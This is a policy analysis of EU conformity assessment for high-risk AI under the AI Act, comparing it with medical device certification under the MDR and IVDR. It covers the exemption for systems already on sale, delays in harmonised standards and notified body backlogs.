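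Whether AI in a household boiler is a safety component depends on what could happen if it fails. AI that schedules the heating to save energy would only cause discomfort or higher bills if it failed. But AI that adjusts combustion could be a safety component if the boiler's design allows a malfunction to release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. The draft predates the 2026 amendment, which adopted essentially the same test.

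The requirement for a third-party assessment excludes more products. Since the amendment, AI in radio equipment is no longer high-risk if the equipment needs that assessment only because it might interfere with other signals. Other product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues asked whether such products "need" a third-party assessment. A strict reading would exempt these products from the high-risk rules, but it would also make part of Article 43 pointless, so the researchers favour a broader reading. The Commission's draft also uses the broader reading. Under it, a toy with an AI safety component can be high-risk even if its maker may legally assess it without a notified body.

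That route is available only once standards cover the AI requirements as well, so some products will need a notified body only until then. If standards are late, the number of products that need one will peak in the first months after the rules take effect, when notified bodies will have the least experience with AI.

### Systems already on sale

The largest legal difference from the device regime is the exemption in Article 111(2) for AI systems already on sale, which lasts until their design changes significantly. According to Recital 39 of the amending law, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the start date can keep selling that type and model with no new duties and no certificate. In principle, an employer could buy a CV-screening tool in 2035 that had never met the high-risk requirements.

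Legacy devices also lost their special status if their design changed significantly, but they had final deadlines too. For AI, the only fixed deadline is August 2030, for systems intended for public authorities. It should cover much of the face recognition used by police and border agencies. A CV tool for private employers has no such deadline. Whether the X-ray software has one may depend largely on whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

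How long the exemption lasts for frequently updated software depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 39 is loosely worded, first stating that the exemption continues while the design "remains unchanged" and then that a significant change ends it. But recitals aren't binding on their own, and Article 111(2) refers to significant changes, so a provider should be able to fix a bug without losing the exemption.

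A recital of the original Act treats a significant change as the same in substance as a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. But an exempt system has never had a conformity assessment under the AI Act, so authorities will have to judge the change without a record of which changes the provider planned or a finding that the system complied to begin with.

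The exemption from assessment matters most for systems that keep learning. During an assessment, a provider can describe in advance how its system will change, and those changes then don't require a new assessment. Providers of exempt systems don't have this option because they never go through the first assessment.

For a CV-screening tool that is updated every month, a security patch or a new layout should leave the exemption under Article 111(2) intact. Replacing the underlying language model would probably end it, since the new model could rank applicants differently and have different biases. Retraining the same model on recent applications is harder to judge. Small updates may also add up to what is effectively a new product, and the article has no rule for assessing them together. The idea of further "units" of one product model suits physical devices better than an online service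 whose customers all get the latest version.

If providers apply the test honestly, software under active development will probably lose the exemption by its next major redesign. But the provider makes the first judgement, and it has a reason to call each change minor. The exemption could also discourage improvements, because a firm that finds a bias in its ranking model might have to choose between fixing it properly and keeping the exemption.

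The wording also gives firms a reason to launch early. A CV tool that reaches its first customer on 1 December 2027 is exempt, while an identical tool launched a day later has to meet every requirement. The incentive is stronger for face recognition because an early launch also avoids assessment by a notified body, though only until 2030 if the system is for public authorities. Firms may not act on this incentive, and some customers may prefer a product that meets the new rules.

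Medical software is harder to rush, because it can't lawfully be sold as a device until it has its MDR certificate. But a manufacturer that gets the certificate and makes its first sale before 2 August 2028 avoids the AI assessment, so firms may press their notified bodies to finish by then. Manufacturers of legacy devices will be competing for the same assessors in the months before that date, as their own deadlines approach.

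### Moving products out of the AI Act's direct reach

The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Manufacturers of industrial robots will now follow the Machinery Regulation, and most of the AI Act won't apply to them directly. The Commission has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Lawmakers wanted to avoid overlapping duties while keeping a consistent level of protection.

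Some machinery will still need outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues note that the Machinery Regulation already requires a third party to assess machine-learning components that perform safety functions and whose behaviour can evolve. The assessor no longer needs a designation under the AI Act, which removes one possible source of delay, but must still understand how the machine's AI works.

For products that stay in Section A, Article 2(13) offers more limited relief. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, that limit AI Act duties where the product's own law already protects people at least as well. These duties include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Commission must specify which systems and duties are affected, and it can't lower the overall level of protection. The acts can't limit Article 43, so they may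 shorten an assessment but can't abolish it.

Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another three. An act that the Commission adopts on the last permitted day might not take effect until February 2028, six months before the rules start for products. Until then, firms and notified bodies would have to prepare for the full list of duties without knowing which ones will still apply.

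The Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025 to simplify the MDR and IVDR would move both regulations to Section B, as lawmakers have since done with machinery. The X-ray software would still need a notified body for its MDR certificate, but that body would not need the separate AI Act designation that Team-NB fears will come too late. The AI requirements would then apply to medical devices only through device law, so patients' protection would depend on what lawmakers and the Commission put in that law.

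The same proposal could also reduce the number of devices that need a notified body. Trevino writes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that it would relax the classification rules for certain devices. If any diagnostic software dropped to class I as a result, its manufacturer could normally certify it without a notified body. That software would also stop being high-risk under Article 6(1) as long as devices remain in Section A, because the AI Act relies on the device class.

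TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, opposes the move. Its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026) warned that the device reform could quietly take medical devices out of the AI Act. The association's members sell tests and certificates, so they have a commercial interest in keeping rules that require them. The warning is still fair, because most of the debate about the reform concerns the burden of device rules rather than the safety of AI.

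RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's reform proposal, with some changes. The Council adopted its own position on 8 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* welcomed parts of that position but criticised it for reducing independent checks and lowering safety requirements for AI. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. Until a new law moves devices to Section B, the manufacturer of the X-ray software has to prepare for two sets of requirements, and its notified body has to prepare to assess both.

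## Missing standards in devices and in AI

The manufacturer of the X-ray software can use standards that device makers and notified bodies have known for years for the medical part of its file, but it has little beyond one new quality management standard for the AI part. Device firms faced a similar gap in 2021, and their experience gives some idea of how well certification works without standards. Missing standards cause an additional problem under the AI Act, which allows some firms to assess their own products only if the standards exist.

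### How the device standards fell behind

The Commission was already seeking comments on a request for device standards in June 2019, according to *EC Seeks Feedback on New and Revised MDR/IVDR Standards* (Mulero, 2019). It adopted the final text, *Commission Implementing Decision of 15.5.2020 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2020), almost a year later. By then the MDR had been in force for three years, and it would have started to apply eleven days later if the pandemic had not delayed it.

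CEN and CENELEC turned the request down on 16 June 2020. The timetable now looked untenable even for the most urgent standards, according to Medtech Insight's *What Next For Standards As CEN/CENELEC Reject MDR/IVDR Commission Request?*

The dispute was about wording. The Commission wanted the standards to cover only what the MDR and IVDR require, and to use the definitions in EU law. But most European device standards are adoptions of international ones, which have to suit the laws of many countries. BSI's *Developments in the standardization request for harmonized standards*, an article on the British standards organisation's website, explains that CEN and CENELEC feared these conditions would make European standards diverge from the international versions. Manufacturers would then have lost some of the benefit of using the same standard in several markets.

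The Commission adopted a second request on 14 April 2021. *MDR/IVDR* (Mezher, 2021) reported that it asked for revisions of some 201 existing standards and for 27 new ones over three years. CEN and CENELEC accepted on 12 May, two weeks before the MDR began to apply. The Commission could not cite any standard under the new regulations before that acceptance, according to BSI's *Standardization request approved for standards to support regulations for medical devices*. In a June 2021 position paper, the trade association MedTech Europe was still waiting for the first few citations. The MDR therefore started without any harmonised standards. Standards cited under the old directives gave no presumption of conformity with the new law.

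The IVDR began to apply a year later. The Commission had started citing standards by then, but it can't have cited many for the IVDR. The European Commission's *Standardisation state of play* (2024), a set of slides for national device authorities, counted 15 cited IVDR standards in October 2024, out of 49 that the Commission had requested. For the MDR it counted 26 out of 277, or 9%.

A year later the total was 38 standards, according to the European Commission's evaluation. Of these, 36 were for the MDR and 17 for the IVDR, with 15 counted under both. The Commission cited more MDR standards in January 2026, on subjects such as neurosurgical implants and clinical investigations. The certification company DQS described another batch in June, nine years after the MDR's adoption. The request runs until December 2028, when the transition for medium-risk legacy devices also ends.

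In its 2024 slides, the Commission attributed the missing standards partly to its own long and complex procedures for citing standards and to difficulties with the consultants who check drafts on its behalf. It also said that CEN and CENELEC lacked resources and experts and had slow drafting procedures. The other causes it listed were coordination with international standards bodies and rulings by the EU's Court of Justice.

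An earlier or less contentious request would have given the MDR some standards from the start, but later ones would probably still have arrived slowly. Between May 2021 and October 2025 the Commission cited fewer than nine standards a year on average, which suggests that a shortage of experts and slow procedures mattered at least as much as the late start.

### What device firms used instead

Medtech Insight's *Medtech Standards Request Advances* reports that the delays had forced the industry to adopt a "Plan B" by March 2021. The obvious substitutes were the international standards themselves. ISO 13485 sets out how a device maker should run its quality management system, and ISO 14971 describes how to identify, reduce and monitor a device's risks. Both are much older than the MDR, so manufacturers and notified bodies knew them well.

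Without a citation, neither standard gave a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer that followed ISO 14971 still had to convince its notified body that this met the MDR's requirements on risk. BSI's article says that the Commission treated the latest edition of a standard as the "state of the art", even where the Official Journal still listed an older one. Not all notified bodies agreed, so the article advised manufacturers to ask theirs first and be ready to justify their choice of edition. European versions of both standards now appear in the European Commission's *CEN-CENELEC Technical Committees / Bodies for healthcare standards, and their harmonised standards* (2024).

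Common specifications filled only a few gaps. The Commission adopted them for certain in vitro diagnostics, and for products such as dermal fillers that the MDR covers even when they have no medical purpose. Unlike standards, common specifications are binding unless a manufacturer can show that its own solution is at least as safe and effective.

For most other questions, firms had to rely on guidance that is not legally binding. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of national device authorities, has published more than 100 documents since 2017. *MDCG 2021-5 Rev. 1* is a 27-page explanation of how standards work under the two regulations.

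Users rated the guidance poorly. In the public consultation for the European Commission's evaluation, about 41% of respondents agreed that it brought legal clarity under the MDR, and about 40% agreed for the IVDR. In the separate call for evidence, 112 of 324 respondents asked for clearer, binding guidance and better alignment between countries. Of those 112, 66 were companies or business associations, 20 were healthcare providers and two were public authorities. Respondents objected to unclear definitions and to advice that was vague or impractical.

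Under the old directives, national authorities also tried to settle differences through informal groups and non-binding guidance. The Commission concluded that this could not secure a high level of safety or a working internal market, which was one reason the EU replaced the directives. During the transition, firms again had to rely on documents that no authority or notified body was obliged to follow.

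Writing so much guidance may also have delayed the standards. In October 2024 the Commission suggested comparing the work of the standards committees with that of the MDCG's subgroups, to avoid duplication and make better use of experts. If some of the same experts were needed for both, writing guidance left them less time to work on standards.

### Whether certification stopped

Although harmonised standards were late, notified bodies issued certificates under the new regulations with few of them to refer to. This supports Caroli's view that a law of this type can apply before its standards are ready.

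But missing standards probably made device certification slower and less predictable, and Team-NB expects the same for AI. In its slides, the European Commission called the lack of standards one of the most significant problems in implementing the two regulations, especially for manufacturers and notified bodies. Its evaluation found that users saw conformity assessment as unpredictable and inefficient. Without an agreed test for a requirement, a manufacturer may learn only during the review that its notified body wanted a different test. It then has to repeat the work, while a competitor with a different notified body may not.

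It is hard to say how much of the trouble came from missing standards. The evaluation attributes some of the trouble to differing interpretations of the law and uneven supervision of notified bodies. Firms had to meet stricter requirements for clinical evidence at the same time.

Comparing the two regulations suggests that missing standards made existing problems worse but were not the main cause. By October 2024 the Commission had cited 31% of the standards it wanted for the IVDR, against 9% for the MDR. If citations were the main source of predictability, users should have been happier with the IVDR. But about 78% of respondents disagreed that the IVDR had produced a robust, transparent, predictable and sustainable system, compared with 75% for the MDR. The comparison is rough because the regulations differ in many other ways, and a simple count gives a minor standard the same weight as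 ISO 13485.

Existing international standards limited the damage for device firms. Following them did not give firms the legal presumption of conformity, but notified bodies accepted much of their technical content. Whether the same is true for AI depends on what AI standards exist.

### The first AI standard

The Commission requested AI standards much earlier, relative to the law's adoption, than it had requested device standards. It sent the request in May 2023, about a year before lawmakers adopted the AI Act, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it. The European Parliament's research service reports that they missed the first deadline, in April 2025. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed.

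One explanation is that the AI committee had more to write from scratch. Nearly nine in ten of the standards in the 2021 device request were revisions of existing ones. For AI, a joint CEN and CENELEC committee has to write standards in ten areas. Longterm Wiki's summary of these areas includes risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The committee also started work from a draft law that Parliament and the Council were still changing.

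The first finished standard is EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems of AI providers. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of that month. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the Official Journal cited the standard on 14 October, in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Since then, providers that follow the standard have been presumed to meet the quality management requirements it covers, a legal benefit that publication alone did not give them. A week after the citation, the European Parliament's briefing described all the other standards as still under development.

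| | Medical devices | High-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| First request | May 2020, three years after the MDR entered into force | May 2023, a year before lawmakers adopted the AI Act |
| Response of CEN and CENELEC | Rejected; accepted a second request in May 2021 | Accepted |
| Type of work | Mostly revisions of existing standards | Mostly new standards |
| First citation | 2021, after the MDR began to apply | October 2026, before the high-risk rules apply |
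| Standards cited | 38 by October 2025 | 1 by October 2026 |

AI is slightly ahead of devices in one respect, with one standard in place more than a year before the first firms must comply, but only because lawmakers postponed the rules. No AI standards had been cited by the original date, 2 August 2026, just as none had been for the MDR by May 2021.

EN 18286 also gives a rough idea of how long the other standards might take. The draft entered public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment, on 30 October 2025, and the citation came just under a year later. At that pace, a draft has to enter public enquiry by about mid-December 2026 to be cited when the Annex III rules start on 2 December 2027. For Annex I systems, a draft has to enter by August 2027. Firms would still have no time to adapt to the final text before the rules start.

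This is a single example. Later standards may move faster now that the committee and the Commission have been through the process once, but they could also be slower. A quality management standard mostly describes procedures, and other industries have had such standards for decades. A standard on accuracy or bias has to specify how to measure them, which is much harder to agree on for software as varied as exam scoring and face recognition.

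On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards organisations develop AI standards more transparently (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The standards will in practice determine what counts as acceptable bias or adequate human oversight, so people outside the committees have good reason to want to see the work. More openness might lengthen the drafting, but it could also prevent objections at the end.

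### What AI firms can fall back on

The closest AI equivalent to ISO 13485 is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023, but it is a weak substitute. In May 2024 the Commission's AI Office signalled that this standard did not completely match the AI Act's final wording, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote EN 18286 as a separate standard.

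CEN and CENELEC had resisted a request on device standards that might have separated European standards from international ones, but they have accepted a separate European text for AI quality management. This text should fit the law better, but a firm that sells in several regions may have to work with two standards. The text also took more than three years to go from request to citation.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers only how an organisation manages its AI and doesn't set the tests that a CV-ranking tool or a face recognition system has to pass. International committees have published other documents, such as ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management, but that one offers guidance and contains no requirements that an assessor could check a product against. Notified bodies had applied ISO 14971 to thousands of devices before the MDR existed, and none of the AI documents has a comparable record.

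Medical AI is in a better position than most high-risk AI. The manufacturer of the X-ray software already has a quality management system and a risk file built on the device standards, and much of this should carry over. It still lacks an agreed way to show, for example, that the training data represent the patients on whom hospitals will use the software. The provider of the CV-screening tool probably has no older standards to build on and is not used to working with them. It can at least start with EN 18286, which applies to every sector.

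The Commission plans to fill some of the gaps with guidance, as it did for devices. Its November 2025 proposal listed twelve sets of guidelines in preparation, on subjects including the high-risk requirements, substantial modification and quality management in small firms. This guidance has been late too. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, its second missed deadline according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Guidance on monitoring after sale, with a template for the monitoring plan, isn't due until 2 September 2027, three months before Annex III providers must have one ready.

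Even with more than 100 guidance documents for medical devices, most respondents were not convinced that the law was clear, so the number of documents is a poor measure of clarity. For AI, guidance can help a provider understand a requirement, but it can't replace a harmonised standard where the law makes self-assessment depend on one.

### When a missing standard means a notified body

Under the MDR, a device's risk class determined who had to assess it, even when standards were missing. Late standards made reviews harder but did not add applicants to the queue.

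The AI Act, by contrast, bars makers of biometric systems and of some products, such as toys, from self-assessment while standards are missing. For products, the amended Article 43(3), as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, allows self-assessment only with standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems.

EN 18286, the only cited AI standard, does not help these firms avoid a notified body. The exception depends on the requirements in Section 2, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EN 18286 covers quality management systems, which Article 17 requires in Section 3. A toy manufacturer could therefore follow the standard in full without covering any of the Section 2 requirements.

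The word "all" also means that if CEN and CENELEC finish every standard except the one on data, the toy manufacturer still needs a notified body. The number of firms that need one will therefore stay high until the last standard is finished, and then it could drop quickly.

Notified bodies would have to hire and train people for biometric systems and toys before the rules start, knowing that much of this work may disappear once the standards arrive. A cautious body might decide the investment isn't worth it, which would make the early shortage worse. Some providers may want an outside certificate anyway to reassure customers, but nobody knows how many.

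Two sentences in the amendment make the rules for products unclear. They say that high-risk status does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure, and that a product does not need third-party assessment just because it contains high-risk AI. They probably mean that manufacturers keep this choice if they meet the condition in the amendment's preceding sentence. A toy manufacturer could argue instead that it may assess itself even without AI standards, although that reading would make the condition pointless. Manufacturers and authorities could disagree about this until the Commission or a court settles it.

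The effect on total demand cannot be calculated, because nobody has counted the products involved. It is probably small compared with the demand from medical devices, where every AI system that counts as high-risk through the MDR already goes to a notified body. In medical AI, late standards add work by making each review longer.

### Common specifications and joint standards

Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, and the Commission has more control over their timing. The Commission could therefore use them to solve the self-assessment problem without waiting for CEN and CENELEC.

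Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications if two conditions are met. First, the standards bodies must have refused the Commission's request for standards, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. Second, the Official Journal must not already cite a suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC have clearly missed their deadlines. The second condition is more debatable, because drafts are in progress and the law does not define a reasonable period. The Commission's case becomes stronger the longer the remaining standards take.

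The device regime offers little evidence that common specifications can work on a large scale, since the Commission used them only for narrow groups of products. To write them for AI, it would probably need many of the same experts who are drafting the standards. Firms might also have to adapt twice, because the Commission must repeal a common specification, or the overlapping parts of it, once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements. Common specifications may be most useful in limited cases, such as when only one requirement still lacks a standard and a single document would restore self-assessment for every affected firm.

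Under the 2026 amendment, authorities must also treat a high-risk system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets certain conditions in that law. The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The amendment's rule could spare some providers duplicate work, but it doesn't change the requirements for accuracy, robustness and other areas. It also can't help the X-ray software, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to medical devices.

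Lawmakers added a longer-term remedy for products. The amended Article 40(2) obliges the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards that help firms comply with both the AI Act and the law governing their product. A joint standard could set out how the manufacturer of the X-ray software can run one risk process and keep one set of records for both laws. It would also partly answer Raposo's objection that a single standard for all sectors is too general to be useful in any.

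Joint standards will probably come too late for the first assessments. The AI request of May 2023 took 41 months to produce one citation. If a joint request went out in December 2026 and took as long, its first citation would come in May 2030, almost two years after the rules start for medical AI. Committees could work faster by adding AI requirements to existing device standards, but those are mostly international. CEN and CENELEC would then have to make a standard fit two EU laws while keeping it close enough to the international text for firms to use it abroad. They rejected the Commission's first device request over a similar conflict.

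## Why notified bodies became scarce for medical devices

Device firms could work around a missing standard, but they needed a notified body to put a new medium- or high-risk device on the market. Notified bodies became scarce because the EU cut supply and raised demand at the same time. Each one needed a new designation before it could certify anything under the MDR or IVDR. Makers of devices already on sale needed new certificates, and makers of most diagnostic tests needed a notified body for the first time.

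### Designating every body again

Even an experienced notified body has to apply to the authority in its own country, which reviews the application. A joint assessment team of experts from the Commission and other countries' authorities then helps examine the body. The body draws up a plan to correct whatever the assessors found wrong, the team gives its opinion on the plan, and the national authority decides. Lawmakers wanted several authorities involved because supervision under the old directives had been uneven.

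Designating a notified body took 1,041 days on average for the MDR and 1,166 for the IVDR, according to the European Commission's evaluation. A body that applied the day the MDR entered into force in May 2017 and took the average time would have been designated at the end of March 2020, two months before the MDR was originally due to apply. Manufacturers would have had those two months to complete an assessment that usually takes more than a year. The timetable was therefore unrealistic even before the pandemic disrupted on-site audits.

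Under the MDR, the two slowest steps in designating a notified body were the on-site checks of its corrections, which took a median of 245 days, and the national authority's decision after the joint team had given its opinion, which took a median of 197 days. The joint team was not involved in either step. Most of the faults that assessors found concerned the bodies' procedures and resources, and the number of faults varied widely between countries. Some of the delay therefore came from bodies that were not ready, and some from national authorities that were slow or unusually strict.

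The process has become faster. The most recent bodies to finish took 745 days for the MDR and 686 for the IVDR, which is still about two years.

Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* lists how many bodies had a designation at the end of each year:

| End of year | MDR | IVDR |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 4 |
| 2021 | 25 | 6 |
| 2022 | 36 | 7 |
| 2023 | 42 | 12 |
| 2024 | 50 | 13 |
| 2025 | 52 | 19 |

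Most of today's notified bodies received their MDR designation after firms already had to comply with the regulation. Of the 51 bodies with an MDR designation in October 2025, 45 had also held one under the old directives. The EU spent years reapproving organisations that mostly knew the work already, although the PIP scandal had given it good reason to check them again.

Applicants withdrew 13 applications, including four from the UK and one from Switzerland. In October 2025, another 12 applications under the MDR and six under the IVDR were still pending.

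### Old certificates and new customers

In April 2022, almost a year after the MDR began to apply, 25,034 certificates under the old directives were still valid, according to the European Commission's *8th notified bodies survey on certifications and applications (MDR/IVDR)* (2024). Notified bodies had received 6,188 applications under the MDR and issued 1,069 certificates. Over the next six months they issued 921 more. At that pace, replacing all the old certificates would have taken more than 13 years, although some didn't need replacing because firms also drop products.

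New types of customer, including the software firms affected by Rule 11, also began applying to notified bodies. Makers of dermal fillers and other products with no medical purpose added only a few hundred requests.

The rules changed more for diagnostics. Under the old directive, manufacturers could certify most tests themselves. The IVDR sorts tests into four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest), and requires a notified body for classes B, C and D. When the IVDR began to apply, only six or seven notified bodies in Europe could certify these tests.

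A third source of demand is changes to certified devices, for which manufacturers often have to go back to their notified body. By February 2024, notified bodies had received 2,535 applications for changes to existing MDR certificates. Two years later the total was 9,724.

Subtracting these changes from the total number of applications leaves about 23,400 in February 2025 and 23,200 in February 2026. The totals are cumulative, so the small fall must come from bodies that revised how they count. Because the remainder barely changed, nearly all the recent growth in MDR applications seems to have come from changes to devices that already had a certificate. Notified bodies will still have to review such changes after the last legacy device is certified. Medical AI will probably add to this work, since software changes more often than devices such as hip implants.

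### What the surveys found

The best figures on certification come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission funded. Starting in April 2023, the institute and its partners, Areté and Civic Consulting, surveyed every notified body designated under either regulation, usually every two months. For earlier years, the institute used data the Commission had collected.

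All the notified bodies answered 18 of the 20 surveys. About 70% answered the second survey and 56% answered the third, so the institute filled the gaps with earlier answers. The 20th survey covers all 53 bodies up to 28 February 2026, although the institute reused old data for one that had changed owners.

| Up to 28 February 2026 | MDR | IVDR |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies with a designation | 52 | 19 |
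| Applications received | 32,898 | 3,418 |
| Certificates issued | 18,010 | 2,318 |
| Applications refused | 989 | 145 |
| Usual time for a quality management certificate | 13–18 months (62% of bodies) | 13–18 months (50% of bodies) |
| Usual time for quality management and product certificates together | 13–18 months (51% of bodies) | 13–18 months (67% of bodies) |

These times start when the manufacturer and the notified body sign a contract. In about two-thirds of cases they sign within two months of the application.

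Certification has not become faster as the number of notified bodies has grown. In February 2024, 54% of bodies said they issued a new MDR quality management certificate within a year, but the share fell to 43% in 2025 and 32% in 2026. Some of the 2024 answers were guesses by bodies that had not yet issued a certificate, which may have made that year look better than it was. The percentages also give equal weight to a body with a handful of certificates and one with a thousand.

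The certification times are also less precise than they look. In the 19th survey, only 17 of 53 notified bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that they had a system that could provide data on how long certification takes.

Notified bodies refuse few applications. The most common reason for refusal under the MDR is that the product falls outside the body's designation, which made up 30% of the reasons given in February 2026. Incomplete applications made up another 25%, and mistakes about whether the product was a device or which class it belonged to made up 16%. A lack of resources at the notified body made up only 6%, compared with 26% in October 2022.

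That fall is consistent with an easing shortage, but refusals are a poor measure of shortage. The survey excludes contacts before a formal application, so it doesn't count a manufacturer that phones five notified bodies and is told they are all full. The figures can also depend on very few bodies, as under the IVDR, where one body accounted for 127 of the 145 refusals.

### Delay on the manufacturer's side

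Notified bodies often say that they are waiting for manufacturers. In the 14th survey, published in 2025, the Austrian National Public Health Institute asked them how the time between contract and certificate was split. On average, the 44 bodies that answered attributed 58% of it to manufacturers, who spend it revising documents, and 42% to themselves.

For a certificate that takes 13 to 18 months, this means roughly 5.5 to 7.5 months with the notified body and 7.5 to 10.5 months with the manufacturer. Even if the notified body reviewed every file instantly, the total could not fall much below seven months unless manufacturers also became faster.

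Notified bodies have an interest in blaming their customers, and their estimates of their own share of the time ranged from 10% to 70%. But a survey of manufacturers and other firms, which the evaluation also used, found that the time was split almost evenly between the two sides. The manufacturer's share is therefore probably large, even if 58% is a little too high.

Incomplete files are part of the reason notified bodies became scarce. Before reviewing the content of a file, a notified body checks that all the documents are there. In February 2026, only 14 of 52 MDR bodies and five of 19 IVDR bodies said that more than half of the files they received passed this check without a request for more information. Clinical evidence is a particular weakness. In the survey for the evaluation, 71% of notified bodies said that more than half of the clinical or performance evaluation reports they received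 were incomplete or inaccurate.

Manufacturers also ask to submit their technical documentation late. In the 19th survey, 48 of 52 MDR bodies had received such requests, and 20 of the 48 said they received them for more than half of their files. Almost all of the 48 said this disrupted their schedules. Manufacturers postponed audits less often, which suggests that they find writing the documentation harder than preparing for an audit. The extended deadlines may also have made some of them less hurried.

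Incomplete files are not always the manufacturer's fault. Some manufacturers are careless, but others were never told clearly what the notified body wanted. This must happen fairly often, since there are few harmonised standards and much of the guidance is vague. Bad files also use up the notified bodies' capacity, because an assessor who has to request the same document three times has less time for other customers.

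Some delays come from outside both the manufacturer and the notified body. A device that contains a medicine needs an extra consultation, normally with a medicines authority. By February 2026, notified bodies had received 1,175 applications for such devices and issued 387 certificates, or about one for every three applications. Across all MDR applications, they had issued more than one for every two.

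### How big is the backlog?

Team-NB publishes its own yearly figures, which cover only its members. They are cumulative, so each year's number includes all earlier applications or certificates.

| End of year | Members reporting | MDR applications | MDR certificates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16 | 1,661 | 180 | 1,481 |
| 2021 | 21 | 4,666 | 892 | 3,774 |
| 2022 | 25 | 9,615 | 2,439 | 7,176 |
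| 2023 | 32 | 14,539 | 4,873 | 9,666 |
| 2024 | 39 | 20,935 | 9,683 | 11,252 |
| 2025 | 41 | 25,978 | 13,953 | 12,025 |

At the end of 2025, members had received 12,025 more applications than they had issued certificates. The number of certificates rose by 4,270 during the year. At that pace, and with no new applications, members would need about 2.8 years to clear the difference, finishing around October 2028, shortly before the last MDR deadline.

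The 12,025 is best read as an upper bound on the applications still open. An application stays in the total even after the notified body refuses it, the manufacturer withdraws it or it moves to another body. An application to change an existing certificate also stays in the total, whether or not it leads to a new one. Some of the applications that are still open are waiting for the manufacturer to send its documents.

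But the bound holds only if each certificate closes one application, and the Austrian institute notes that one application can lead to several certificates. In that case, the difference would understate the number of applications still open. The 2.8-year figure is even less certain. Across all notified bodies, nearly half of the MDR certificates issued by February 2026 were not first-time certificates, so manufacturers waiting for their first certificate may wait longer than the overall pace suggests.

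Changes in membership also distort Team-NB's yearly figures. When a notified body joins, its earlier applications and certificates enter the total all at once, so several years' work looks like one year's. Seven more members reported in 2024 than in 2023, but only two more in 2025 than in 2024. This probably explains why Team-NB's figures show 11% fewer new certificates in 2025 than in 2024, while the Commission-funded surveys of all bodies show a rise of 12% over roughly the same period.

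It is unclear even whether the backlog grew or shrank during 2025, because two slides in Team-NB's survey give different figures for 2024 applications. The backlog grew by 773 if the figure was 20,935 and shrank slightly if it was 21,847.

The surveys of all bodies avoid the membership problem and give a similar first answer. In February 2026 applications exceeded certificates by 14,888, which is about 2.6 years of work at the previous year's pace. The answer changes a lot depending on how the other categories are treated:

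- Leaving out refusals and all applications for changes, but still counting every certificate, gives a difference of about 4,200, or less than nine months of work.
- Leaving out the same applications and counting only first-time certificates gives about 12,500.

The number of manufacturers' applications waiting for a first certificate is probably somewhere between these figures. The backlog is serious either way, but public data are not enough to tell whether notified bodies could clear it in one year or would need three or more.

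### Headcount, scope or predictability

For medical devices, the Commission's evaluation concludes that notified bodies have recovered roughly the capacity they had under the old directives, and that stakeholders no longer see capacity as a main problem. The 19th survey supports this, since 48 of the 52 MDR bodies were taking new customers at the end of 2025. Bodies under the two regulations had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time staff working on assessments. Team-NB's members cut staff in 2025, but the total for all bodies barely changed in the second half of the year.

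Returning to the old capacity may not be enough, because the MDR demands more evidence than the directives did and each file takes more work. The Commission says it lacks the data on demand to judge whether resources are sufficient. The number of notified bodies is a poor guide to capacity. Two of Team-NB's 41 members have each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the two regulations, while half have issued 68 or fewer. A newly designated body may add very little capacity for years.

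Scope limits the choice of notified body for some products. Authorities granted bodies 92% of the codes they applied for, each covering a type of medical device. But few bodies cover the most complex devices, such as active implants, because these need specialised experts. A body that wants to add codes later must repeat the whole designation process, and only three of nine such requests had been completed by the time of the evaluation. A manufacturer of an unusual implant may therefore struggle to find a notified body even while other bodies have room for more customers. Some applications refused as out of scope were probably just sent to the wrong body.

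Predictability now looks like the bigger problem for most medical devices. National authorities supervise notified bodies separately, with different procedures and no direct central oversight, and the bodies interpret the requirements differently. More firms disagreed than agreed that assessments had become more consistent than under the directives. All notified bodies publish their fees, but most don't use the common template, so a small firm can't easily compare prices. If a body doesn't track its own timelines, the firm also can't get a reliable estimate of how long certification will take.

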